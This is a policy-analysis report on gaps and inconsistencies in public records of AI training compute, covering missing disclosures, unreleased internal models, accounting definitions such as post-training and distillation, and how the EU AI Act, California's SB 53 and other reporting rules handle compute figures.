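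The causes of the rest of the fall are harder to separate. Six of the nine returning companies scored lower than in 2024: Mistral by 37 points, Meta by 29, OpenAI by 14, Google by 6, Anthropic by 5 and Amazon by 2. Many of the 2025 indicators were new or more specific, so a company could lose points without disclosing any less than before. To separate the effect of the changed indicators from that of reduced disclosure, someone would have to score the 2024 documents against the 2025 indicators.

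The team also changed how it collected evidence. In 2024 every company it scored submitted a report, and several revealed FLOP counts and hardware for the first time. In 2025 the team had to search for the information itself for six companies, including Mistral and Anthropic. Companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher, so Mistral's score probably dropped so sharply partly because it didn't submit one. Even so, the public lost a source of information, because the 2024 reports contained facts that the companies had published nowhere else.

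New questions are a weaker explanation for compute, because the compute indicators stayed largely the same apart from a clearer distinction between development and the final run. The case of AI21 Labs doesn't depend on scoring. The Israeli developer disclosed training compute of 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 and no figure in 2025, even though its overall score of 66 still put it among the top three.

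In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) examined whether each new model comes with as much information as the one before it, which an index of companies can't show. They applied 24 of the index's indicators to pretraining for 41 entries from 17 model families, where an entry is one release or several model sizes documented together. ChatGPT made a first pass through the technical reports and related official documents, and both researchers then checked every decision. They did not code the documents independently, so they could not measure how often two readers would disagree.

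In 24 comparisons between successive releases, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. Later releases lost 38 indicators that earlier ones had met and gained 28. Ten of the losses and six of the gains were among the four compute indicators. Only two of the 41 entries met the criterion for disclosing the compute of the final training run.

Only two of the 41 models in the audit, about 5%, met its criterion, compared with Epoch AI's fill rate of 38%. This is despite all 41 having downloadable weights and nearly all having a technical report. The gap comes mostly from the strictness of the criterion. A report that gives GPU-hours without enough detail on the method or the training stage doesn't meet it, although a database keeper can still use the figure. The documents disclose the size of the training data for 37 of the 41 models, and anyone can count the parameters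 of a model they can download. So although developers rarely give a full account of their compute, outsiders should be able to estimate it at least roughly for about nine in ten of these models using the rule of six.

The Allen Institute's OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 each met 17 of the audit's 24 indicators, but they didn't meet the same ones. OLMo 3 gained three, including the one for compute hardware, and lost three, including the ones for final-run compute and the compute provider. Yet Morrison and colleagues published OLMo 3's GPU-hours for each stage in a separate paper, which someone who reads only the main report could easily miss.

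The method is also somewhat biased towards finding losses. Islam and Zaman judged all releases by the documents available in 2026, and older models have had more time to accumulate them. They credited a newer model with its predecessor's documentation only if the developer had stated that it still applied. Some of the 38 losses may therefore be unchanged practices that developers did not describe again. This makes little difference to someone maintaining a database, who would still be guessing if they copied last year's figure into this year's row.

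### Runs that never become entries

Both audits cover models that developers released, but most training runs produce no released model. DeepSeek's technical report on DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, counts only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. That training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips: 2.664 million for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the model to longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost $5.576 million.

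Many news stories in January 2025 nonetheless treated the $5.6 million as the cost of developing the model. At the companies Denain and Wu studied, final runs took 9.6% to 22.6% of spending. If V3's final run took a similar share of DeepSeek's spending, the total behind V3 would have been about $25 million to $58 million at the same price per hour. This is only an illustration, because the companies' shares cover a year's work on many models, and DeepSeek has not published its own share.

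Most of the missing runs are small experiments. A database of models isn't meant to include them, and even published ones can be left out. Epoch AI lists *Scaling scaling laws with board games* as an example of work that does not qualify. The paper used small models, none of them notable in its own right, to study how performance changes with compute.

Large models that developers train but don't release are a more serious omission, since any one of them may have used as much compute as a released model. Claude 3.5 Opus is a possible case. Anthropic said in 2024 that it would release the model later that year, then removed the date from its website. *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, a December 2024 article in the newsletter Understanding AI, collects the competing explanations. Bloomberg had reported that the schedule had slipped. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Anthropic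 had finished the model, found that it performed well, and withheld it to generate training data and judge outputs for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In January 2025, Dario Amodei denied that any larger or more expensive model had been involved in training 3.5 Sonnet.

Outsiders can't tell from this whether a run was completed, let alone how large it was. If SemiAnalysis was right, it would also be hard to decide where to record the compute. A model that only produces training data is not a base model, so the Opus run would have improved a listed model without appearing in that model's row or in a row of its own.

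In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had unreleased models. On 22 November, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. According to 机器之心, the accompanying chart included one unreleased model from November, with a loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic responded on 4 December with a chart that includes three unreleased models and gives scores on the company's combined benchmark index.

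| Anthropic model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, its strongest released model | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Kaplan's caption identifies the November model as the strongest model that Anthropic uses internally. It leads Fable 5.2 by 6.9 points, more than the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. 机器之心 lists six Claude models on the chart from August onwards, three released and three unreleased, so a complete list of Anthropic's releases would have contained only half of them.

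The charts show that these models exist but give no compute figures. Converting a loss into FLOP would require knowing how efficiently each company trained at the time, which the companies keep secret. OpenAI attributes the faster fall in its losses in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, but doesn't say how much each contributed. The two companies' losses also aren't comparable, because OpenAI measured its own on an internal codebase, and developers use different test data and split text into tokens differently.

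The points on a chart may not all represent separate pretraining runs. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have equal losses, which suggests that Anthropic built them on one base model. The August internal model is so close in loss to Fable 5.2 that it might be an earlier version of that model. If so, a record that added a full run for each point would count much of the compute twice.

Both companies published voluntarily, as part of an argument about whether developers should agree on limits to their progress, and Kaplan remarks that laboratories rarely share such data. Microsoft followed OpenAI with one figure, a loss of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base. The AI blog thezvi reproduces it, along with calls for Google to publish too. Companies have little reason to plot their failures, so charts like these are better evidence of unreleased successes than of failed runs.

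### Why the gaps are not random

The chance that a training run is missing from the public record depends on its size, its age, who did it and how well it went. Researchers therefore can't treat the recorded runs as a fair sample and scale up the totals.

Commercial secrecy keeps reliable figures for the largest training runs out of the public record. Stanford HAI concludes that the most capable models are now the least transparent. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says that publishing even the loss figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Developers that release their models openly have less to protect, and may want outside engineers to understand and adopt them. The best-documented large models therefore tend to be open ones such as Llama 3.1, which estimators use to guess the training compute of closed models.

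Epoch AI's search method also favours publicised models. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) describes looking for models above 10^23 FLOP by monitoring the announcements and publications of prominent laboratories, which works only if the laboratory announces something. Epoch AI says its coverage is most thorough for language and vision models since 2018, probably worse for specialised areas such as audio generation, and sparse before 2010, a period for which the table has only 215 models.

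Failed training runs are also missing from the record. If a company tries to train a large model three times, fails twice, and releases the third, the record has one row, for the successful run. The table therefore makes it look as if training runs that use 10^26 FLOP nearly always succeed.

The record is weakest for the newest models, because a model may be used internally for months before its release, and it takes more time to add an entry and then estimate the training compute. The delay matters most when progress is fast. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the released Claude models alone could be read as one sudden jump in capability, but that a lasting acceleration is much harder to deny when the internal models are included.

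One unreleased model trained with 10^26 FLOP used ten times as much compute as a thousand missing models trained with 10^22 FLOP each, combined. A few very large models therefore probably account for most of the compute missing from the record, even though most of the missing models are probably small.

### Measuring coverage

Fill rates are the easiest measure of coverage, but they can change for reasons unrelated to disclosure. If Epoch AI added 500 obscure models without compute figures, its fill rate would fall from 38% to 34%. If it instead used benchmark scores to estimate 500 of the missing figures, the rate would rise to 52%. Separate rates for reported and estimated figures, broken down by release year and model size, would be much more informative, though they would still describe only the models already in the table.

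Old copies of the database can reveal how many models were added late. Its maintainers can compare the number of models listed for 2024 in a copy from a year ago with the number listed now. If the current number is a fifth higher, the current count for 2025 probably needs a similar correction. This method can't detect models that are never added.

Researchers could estimate how many models are missing from every list by using biologists' technique for counting animals. Suppose one list has 100 models, another has 80, and 40 appear on both. The second list includes 40% of the models on the first. If it also includes 40% of all models, the total is 80 / 0.4, or 200. The two lists together include 140 different models, so about 60 are on neither.

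The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, but lists of AI models seldom are. Epoch AI drew on earlier datasets when it built its own, and every compiler reads the same announcements. If the second compiler copied some names from the first, so that 60 of its 80 models are on both lists, the estimated total drops to 100 × 80 / 60, or about 133. The two lists together contain 120 models, so only 13 appear to be missing. If there are really 200 models, the number missing is actually 80. The estimate can also be too low without any copying, because a well-known model is likely to be on both lists and an obscure one on neither.

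The method cannot count models that no compiler could have found. If companies also had 50 internal models that they had never mentioned, neither list would include them, so the overlap and the estimate of 200 would not change. Two lists drawn from public announcements can only be used to estimate how many announced models are missing. Anthropic's chart revealed three unannounced models because it came from inside the company.

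## How changed definitions and reclassified runs break the series

A model's recorded training compute can change even though its training did not. A database keeper may decide to count another stage of training, or a developer may move a model into a different category, and the record then shows a rise or fall caused only by the new definition or category. These changes are harder to notice than missing values because every cell still has a number.

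### Choices that change a figure

The biggest choice is usually which training stages to count. Leaving out post-training used to make little difference, but it would omit about a fifth of the compute DeepSeek used for R1.

A record keeper who includes reinforcement learning must also decide whether to count the compute used to generate the model's attempts at tasks. Suppose a model with 200 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts and then trains on 2 trillion of them. Generation takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP, at two FLOP per parameter per token, and training takes 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, at six FLOP per parameter per token. Counting both gives 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly three times the figure for training alone.

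Many developers also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher, a technique known as distillation. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that the teacher's training should count toward the model's total, because a developer could otherwise report a low figure by shifting most of the compute to the teacher. They call this the distillation loophole and argue that the Frontier Model Forum's counting rules leave it open. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which was trained partly on R1's outputs, although its widely quoted cost of about $6 million excludes R1's training. The case also shows that compute can be hard to assign to one model, because DeepSeek built the released version of R1 on V3's base model. If each model's figure includes everything that contributed to it, some compute appears in both.

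Synthetic data raises a similar problem. Casper and colleagues would count the compute used to create a dataset, whereas Erben and colleagues would leave out synthetic data that other models could reuse. This choice can matter a great deal because generating the data for Olmo 3 took over three times as many GPU-hours as the final runs, though on different chips. A developer that buys data generated by another company's model usually doesn't know how much compute was used to generate it. In that case, Casper and colleagues would accept a reasonable estimate, such as one based on the market price of compute.

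Casper and colleagues also propose exempting work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, and open resources that the developer got for free. Both exemptions give developers a reason to relabel work. A company could label a fine-tuning run as safety work even if it also improves the model, so the researchers would require a justification that an auditor can check. A company could also publish a partly trained base model so that it qualifies as an open resource. To prevent this, the researchers suggest that regulators could still count anything the developer itself released in roughly the six months before development began.

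How records count operations in different number formats affects long-term trends. Epoch AI doesn't adjust for the format, and for some older models it counts integer operations instead of floating-point ones. Weighting operations by the chip time they take would halve the figure for an 8-bit run on H100s. Epoch AI attributes an eightfold gain in efficiency to lower-precision formats, or about 23% a year over ten years. Adjusting for this gain would reduce the growth in compute for the largest models from about 4x a year to a little over 3x.

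Even a new estimation method can change a figure. For Llama 2 70B, Epoch AI calculates 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP from the GPU-hours and 8.4 × 10^23, or 9% more, from the parameters and tokens. The difference hardly matters for one model, but switching methods for every model released after a certain date would create a small step in the series.

### Two releases from one base model

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. A developer pretrains a base model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, adds 3 × 10^25 FLOP of post-training, and publishes the result as release 1. It then trains release 1 further with another 4 × 10^25 FLOP to produce release 2. In total, the developer has used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

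| Definition (figures in 10^25 FLOP) | Release 1 | Release 2 | Sum | Releases above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 8 | 8 | 16 | Neither |
| Cumulative | 11 | 15 | 26 | Both |
| Compute new to each release | 11 | 4 | 15 | Release 1 |

The two cumulative figures add up to 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 1.1 × 10^26 more than the developer used, because both include the base run and release 1's post-training. The pretraining-only sum of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP is close to the correct total only because it counts the base run twice and leaves out 7 × 10^25 FLOP of later training, and these errors nearly cancel.

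The trend between releases also depends on the definition. Training compute stays flat if only pretraining counts, rises by 36% on the cumulative definition, and falls by 64% if only the compute new to each release counts. A record keeper who used the pretraining figure for release 1 and the cumulative figure for release 2 would report an 88% rise.

The cumulative figure is the best of the three for comparing models, since release 2 benefits from all the earlier training. New compute is the right measure for adding up a developer's total compute use. The law's counting rules determine which figure matters for a legal threshold.

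Other choices could move these releases across the 10^26 threshold. If 2 × 10^25 of release 1's post-training compute went into generating attempts, a record keeper who excludes generation would report a cumulative figure of 9 × 10^25. If the developer had published the base model openly a year before starting on release 1, the open-resource exemption would reduce the two releases' figures to 3 × 10^25 and 7 × 10^25.

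To avoid double counting, a record keeper has to know which model each release was trained from. If release 2 had started from the base model instead of from release 1, its cumulative figure would be 12 × 10^25, while the developer's total would still be 15 × 10^25. Epoch AI names a base model for 709 of its 3,731 entries but has separate fine-tuning compute for only 260, so at least 449 models with a known base have no separate figure for the added compute. Subtracting the base's compute from the total is possible if both are on record, but the result is unreliable when the added training is small and both figures are rough estimates.

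When Epoch AI projects how many models will exceed various thresholds, it counts only notable models "involving a new training run". This excludes lightly modified copies of large models, but people could disagree about whether release 2, with 4 × 10^25 FLOP of continued training, involves a new run. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators might treat a family of models as one unit, though they don't work out the rules. The invented family would then have a single entry of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

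### Changes in Epoch AI's categories

Epoch AI keeps fine-tuning compute in a separate column, and its descriptions of the main compute column don't quite match. It defines training compute in its list of fields as the total of pretraining and fine-tuning. In its estimation guidance, it includes pretraining and any base models in the total but says fine-tuning compute goes in its own column. Someone who read only the guidance might add the two columns together. For release 1, with 11 in the main column and 3 in the fine-tuning column, that would give 14 and count the fine-tuning twice.

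Epoch AI's file on frontier models has separate columns for the compute of the base model, post-training, and distillation or synthetic data. DataHub's *API Access*, a page on a site that redistributes public datasets, lists these columns from a March 2026 copy of the file. Users can apply their own definition of training compute to the models for which these columns are filled in.

Epoch AI has narrowed its definition of "frontier model". In September 2025, it applied the label to models that were in the top 10 by training compute when released, and it still did so in July 2026. By late November, it had limited the label, which 138 models then had, to the top 5. Epoch AI had also clarified the criterion in May 2025, according to its changelog, which does not give the old and new wording.

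Suppose the ten largest models at some date used 50, 40, 30, 20, 20, 10, 10, 8, 7 and 5 units of compute. The average is 20 for all ten and 32 for the top five. A chart that switched from the top ten to the top five at that date would show a 60% jump without any new training, equal to about four months of growth at 4 times a year. Applying the narrower definition to every year would avoid this jump, because the whole line would move up and its slope might barely change. Epoch AI, for example, has published a comparison of Chinese and other models based on the rolling top 10 in each group, and extending it with top-5 data would create such a jump.

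On 22 July 2025, Epoch AI also extended its documentation from notable models to all the models it records. This made the phrase "models in Epoch AI's database" ambiguous, although Epoch AI did not necessarily add the other models that day. In November 2026, 1,128 of the 3,731 models met at least one notability criterion. Comparing an older count of notable models with a newer count of all models would therefore make the database appear to more than triple because of the wording alone.

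Epoch AI does not define "notable" consistently. The citation threshold is more than 5,000 in its inclusion criteria but 1,000 on the database's main page. The minimum cost also rises over time, even though the wording of the criterion stays the same, because it is set at 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far. A model that cost $2 million qualifies on cost while the most expensive model cost no more than $200 million, but not once another developer spends $300 million. Trends in notable models therefore partly reflect this rising minimum.

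### The GPT-4.5 system card

Developers also change their labels. OpenAI removed the words "not a frontier model" from the system card for GPT-4.5, the document describing how it tested the model. The original *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), dated 27 February, includes the sentence "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model, but it is OpenAI's largest LLM" (large language model). Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, reported that the company deleted the line within hours, for unclear reasons. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, an AI newsletter article, also notes that the updated card lacks it.

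OpenAI based the label on capability, arguing that GPT-4.5 added no new frontier capabilities beyond those of its reasoning models and scored below o1, o3-mini and deep research on most tests for dangerous capabilities. Interconnects called it a frontier model anyway, because it was the biggest model the public had ever been able to try. It would almost certainly have qualified under Epoch AI's definition too, which depends only on compute. A list of frontier models based on OpenAI's description would have left GPT-4.5 out that morning and might have included it by the evening.

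Such a label can also determine which documents a developer publishes. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, a spokesperson told the technology news site TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model, so there won't be a separate system card" (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). The missing card probably took little from the record of training compute, since Kahn notes that OpenAI had not disclosed even the size of GPT-4.5, which did get a card.

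### How a reclassification would appear

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on how companies that rent out computing power could help regulate AI, distinguishes the amount of compute a customer uses from the kind of work it is used for. The total amount is useful even if the kind of work is unknown, because no single job can have used more than the total. The distinction also helps detect reclassification, because relabeling a job changes the kind of work on record but not the amount of compute.

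In this invented example, a developer reports its compute by category, in arbitrary units, and uses the same number of chips throughout.

| Category | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 60 | 61 | 41 | 42 |
| Product development | 10 | 10 | 31 | 31 |
| Serving customers | 30 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Total | 100 | 102 | 103 | 104 |

In quarter 3, training falls by 20 and product development rises by 21, while the total hardly changes. The company may have started to count some of its reinforcement learning as product development. This is the most likely explanation if its report for that quarter also includes a new definition of product development.

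A company that finished a large training run and gave the chips to its product teams would produce the same table, so the pattern doesn't prove that only the labels changed. Someone with access to the job records could check by sorting the quarter 3 jobs under the quarter 2 definitions. Training would come to about 62 if the company only changed the labels, and would stay at 41 if the work itself changed.

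Outsiders have to rely on weaker evidence, such as whether the company released new products at about the time its product development compute rose. They can also compare compute with cost. Casper and colleagues recommend separate legal thresholds for the two, partly so that each can be used to check the other for errors or fraud. If a developer cuts the compute figure for an old model by a third but leaves its stated cost unchanged, it has probably changed how it counts compute or corrected an error. If compute and cost don't match in this way between two different models, however, cheaper chips could be the reason.

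In a database of models, the sign of a changed definition is many old figures changing on the same day, or more models exceeding 10^26 FLOP without any new releases. These checks are less useful if the scope of the total also changes. If a company stopped counting synthetic data generation as compute at all, it would report a lower total, and only its chips and spending would stay the same.

### Keeping figures comparable

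Definitions need to change over time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises lawmakers to allow thresholds to be updated and, if necessary, the measures behind them to be replaced. Casper and colleagues want regulators to review thresholds and counting standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months. Each revision could create another break in the series, and Casper and colleagues' principles don't cover what to do with figures reported under an earlier standard.

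The rules for national greenhouse gas inventories cover changes of method. Countries estimate their emissions for every year since a base year, and their methods keep improving. The basic rule, in the Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Time Series Consistency* (2006), a summary of the guidelines, is to use the same method and data sources for the whole series as far as possible. When the method has to change, countries should recalculate the earlier years and document the old figure, the new figure, the percentage difference and the reason, according to Witi, Romano and colleagues (2019) in *Time Series Consistency*, a chapter of the updated guidelines. If the invented record switched from pretraining compute only to cumulative compute, its documentation would show a change from 8 to 11 (+37.5%) for release 1 and from 8 to 15 (+87.5%) for release 2.

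The guidelines also cover categories that used to be negligible and have since grown, as post-training has. A country should estimate such a category for every year since the activity began, or explain why it can't. A compute database could likewise add post-training to its older entries, or state that it was probably under 10% of the total for models before a certain date.

Sometimes the data needed to apply a new method to old years no longer exist. If both methods are available for some later years, Witi and colleagues scale the old figures by the average ratio between them:

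restated figure = old figure × average of (new method ÷ old method) over the overlapping years

In the guidelines' example, an imaginary country estimated methane from charcoal production with an old method for 2001 to 2010 and with a better one for only 2004 to 2010. Over the seven overlapping years, the ratio of new to old estimates ranges from 0.90 to 0.96 and averages 0.93. Multiplying the old 2001 estimate of 4,000 by 0.93 gives an adjusted figure of 3,720. The guidelines recommend an overlap of several years and advise against the technique if the ratio isn't stable.

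This would work perfectly for a database that had counted a multiplication and an addition as one operation and now counts them as two, because the ratio is always 2. It would work badly for post-training, where the ratio varies between models. In the invented family, the ratio of cumulative to pretraining compute is 1.375 for release 1 and 1.875 for release 2, an average of 1.625. Applying that average to an older model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining would give a total of 3.25 × 10^25 FLOP. If pretraining was 90 to 99% of that model's total, the correct figure is 2.0 to 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

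Itemised records make such ratios unnecessary. Casper and colleagues propose that developers report each activity separately, with its purpose, the calculation behind its figure, and the reasons for any estimate or exemption. With separate figures of 8, 3 and 4 for the invented family, anyone could calculate all three rows of the table above and restate them later without asking the developer again. However, such reports contain sensitive information, which might leak from the regulator.

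Users also need dated copies of the record. Epoch AI updates its downloadable files every day, so an analysis that cites the database without a date may be impossible to reproduce. The changelog helps users track changes in definitions, but it doesn't list revisions to individual models. The files that DataHub copied in March 2026 include the date each entry was last modified, but not its earlier values. Copying can also introduce errors. DataHub gives the size of the main table as about 21,600 rows, six times the number of models Epoch AI listed in June 2026, probably because a program counted every line of the longer notes as a row.

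Publishing the old and new measures side by side for a while also helps. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index of the capacity to run AI models that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as speed. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year on this measure, while plain compute capacity grew 2.6 times. A chart that switched from one measure to the other halfway through would have made growth appear to accelerate suddenly. For training compute, the overlap should probably be long enough to include several large models from different developers, because a new definition affects some models much more than others.

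Reporting laws may create another break, because they can produce exact figures for new models while leaving the old estimates unchanged. Witi and colleagues discuss the same problem with emissions trading schemes, which gave countries measurements from individual plants for recent years only. They advise checking that the new data cover the whole sector, and then whether the findings also apply to earlier years. Suppose outsiders estimated a developer's 2025 model at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP when it really used 8 × 10^25, and the developer then reports exactly 1.5 × 10^26 for its 2026 model. The record would show no growth between the two models, even though the developer's training compute nearly doubled.

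## What reporting laws put on record

Several laws use training compute to decide which developers they cover, but of the rules now in force, only the EU's AI Act requires developers to give regulators a figure, which is kept confidential. Under California's and New York's laws, developers determine for themselves whether a model took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. If it did, they must publish safety documents, but these need not mention compute.

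| Regime | Line, in FLOP | What developers file about compute | Who sees it | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | 10^25 | A notification, and a figure in the technical documentation | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53, in force | 10^26 | No figure | Nobody outside the company | $1 million per violation |
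| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 | Safety documents on California's pattern | The public and the state, for those documents | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025 | 10^26 | Reports on training runs and large clusters | The federal government | None in the order itself |
| US federal framework of 2026 | Secret, if there is one | Unknown | Federal agencies | None, as taking part is voluntary |

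### The EU AI Act

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that guidelines the Commission issued on 18 July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it generates text, images or video.

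The lower threshold matters for the record because the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, unless the model is free and open-source and poses no systemic risk. Under Annex XI, this documentation must include the computing resources used for training, such as the number of floating-point operations. Developers give it to the AI Office, the Commission's body for these rules, on request. The Commission should therefore be told of every model above 10^25 FLOP that reaches the European market. It can request figures for many of the models between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, but it doesn't routinely receive them.

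The Act's preamble defines cumulative compute to include everything done to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, and names pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The guidelines accept estimates that are within 30% of the true value as far as the developer can tell. This allowance is sensible given how utilisation varies, but it makes the 10^25 FLOP threshold slightly less exact, because a developer could honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that really took 1.04 × 10^25.

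The guidelines also count anything a developer does to a model after its large pretraining run as part of the same model's life cycle. The two releases in the last section's invented example shared a base, so they would be one model in the EU's records, with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI would give them two rows, so matching the two records would require knowing which releases share a base.

A different rule applies when a company modifies someone else's model. The company becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, for example, the modification goes on record only if it took more than 10^25 FLOP. A company that doesn't know the original's compute, as must often be the case, uses a third of the legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

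The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. The list does not have to include compute. In October 2026, Rijo still used Epoch AI's June 2025 count of models above the compute threshold, which suggests that no official list had become the usual reference.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so for a missing notification or for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests for documents, so a false compute figure can itself lead to a fine. The Act has allowed the Commission to impose these fines only since 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

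### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Because integer operations count, a developer cannot lower its total by switching to an integer format. The total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Both releases in the invented example would be frontier models, at 1.1 × 10^26 and 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

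Unlike the EU's preamble, SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining, 10^25 for post-training and 3 × 10^25 to generate data for the model. The total is 1.2 × 10^26 under the EU's rules but arguably 9 × 10^25 under SB 53, which would leave the model outside the Californian law. Neither text expressly addresses how to treat the training of a teacher model.

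A start-up that lightly fine-tunes somebody else's very large model doesn't become a frontier developer, because the definition is based on the compute that the person "has used, or intends to use". A company that has started a large enough training run does qualify, so the law can cover it before it has a finished model.

Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must give the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, its languages and kinds of output, its intended uses and the restrictions on its use. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and publish a general safety framework. Neither list of requirements includes training compute. A developer that includes training compute in these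 documents may redact it as a trade secret if the developer describes the redaction and keeps the full text for five years.

A system card does not show whether a model was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, unless the developer says so. SB 53 requires a report only for models above that threshold, but it accepts a system card in place of a separate report, and developers also publish cards for smaller models. OpenAI published one for GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI puts at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, before SB 53 existed.

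Even less is recorded about models that a company keeps for its own use. SB 53 requires the report only when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to third parties. For internal use, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their risk assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Those summaries are exempt from California's public records law and don't have to include a compute figure.

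The ban on false statements has a similar gap, since it doesn't list compute figures. It covers materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. A false compute figure would matter mainly if the developer used it to avoid publishing a required document, because failing to publish is itself a violation. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) puts the penalty for large developers at up to $1 million per violation, enforced by the state's Attorney General.

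New York's Governor signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. According to Rijo, it has the same 10^26 threshold and revenue test. When the state announced the law in December 2025, it said that penalties would be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and that the law would take effect on 1 January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with such a law, also based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Additional state laws won't necessarily produce more data on compute if they copy one that doesn't require any.

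### Federal reporting before and after 2025

For a little over a year, the US federal government required companies to report on training runs above 10^26 FLOP, including planned ones, along with their security measures and the results of safety tests. The requirement came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, which set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

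The order also required reports on large computing clusters, regardless of their location or use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the threshold as 10^20 operations per second, with fast networking between the machines. That is about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit peak speed. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Requiring reports on both clusters and training runs was useful because a regulator who knew of a cluster that size but received no report of a large run could ask its owner what it was being used for. No current state law has an equivalent cluster-reporting requirement.

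The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation ended the duty to report and, with it, the only American register of training runs. Ansari takes the episode as proof that such reporting is administratively workable, but notes that nobody had tested how accurate or complete the reports would be if a company tried to evade reporting.

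Little about the current federal arrangement is public. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, set up a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) and *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) report that the White House then decided to keep the framework secret. De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, could find no published criteria for which models it covers. Coverage may depend on a capability test, with no compute threshold. De Mooy adds that the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's model-testing body, to stop publishing its assessments.

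Bills in Congress could change this. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would return to a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, according to De Mooy. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, the FRONTIER Act would write the California and New York approach into federal law and permanently override the states' own versions. One official in the Commerce Department would then be responsible for enforcement.

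### A full register that outsiders can't read

If every developer complied with the EU's rules and reported accurate figures, the Commission would have a complete record of the largest models on the European market, but forecasters outside the Commission would know no more than they do now. The figures may not be accurate, and Ansari finds that no jurisdiction has an independent technical means of checking them.

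Publishing only the names of models above 10^25 FLOP would settle doubtful cases near that threshold, such as the 22 models that Epoch AI could neither place above it nor rule out. The list would not show how training compute grew, because a model on it could have used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP or 5 × 10^26, roughly as much as Grok 4. The same is true of a threshold at 10^26. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4 took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so an official statement that it was above 10^26 would narrow that range from a factor of four to a factor of two. The same statement would add nothing for a model that outsiders already place between 3 and 8 × 10^26 FLOP.

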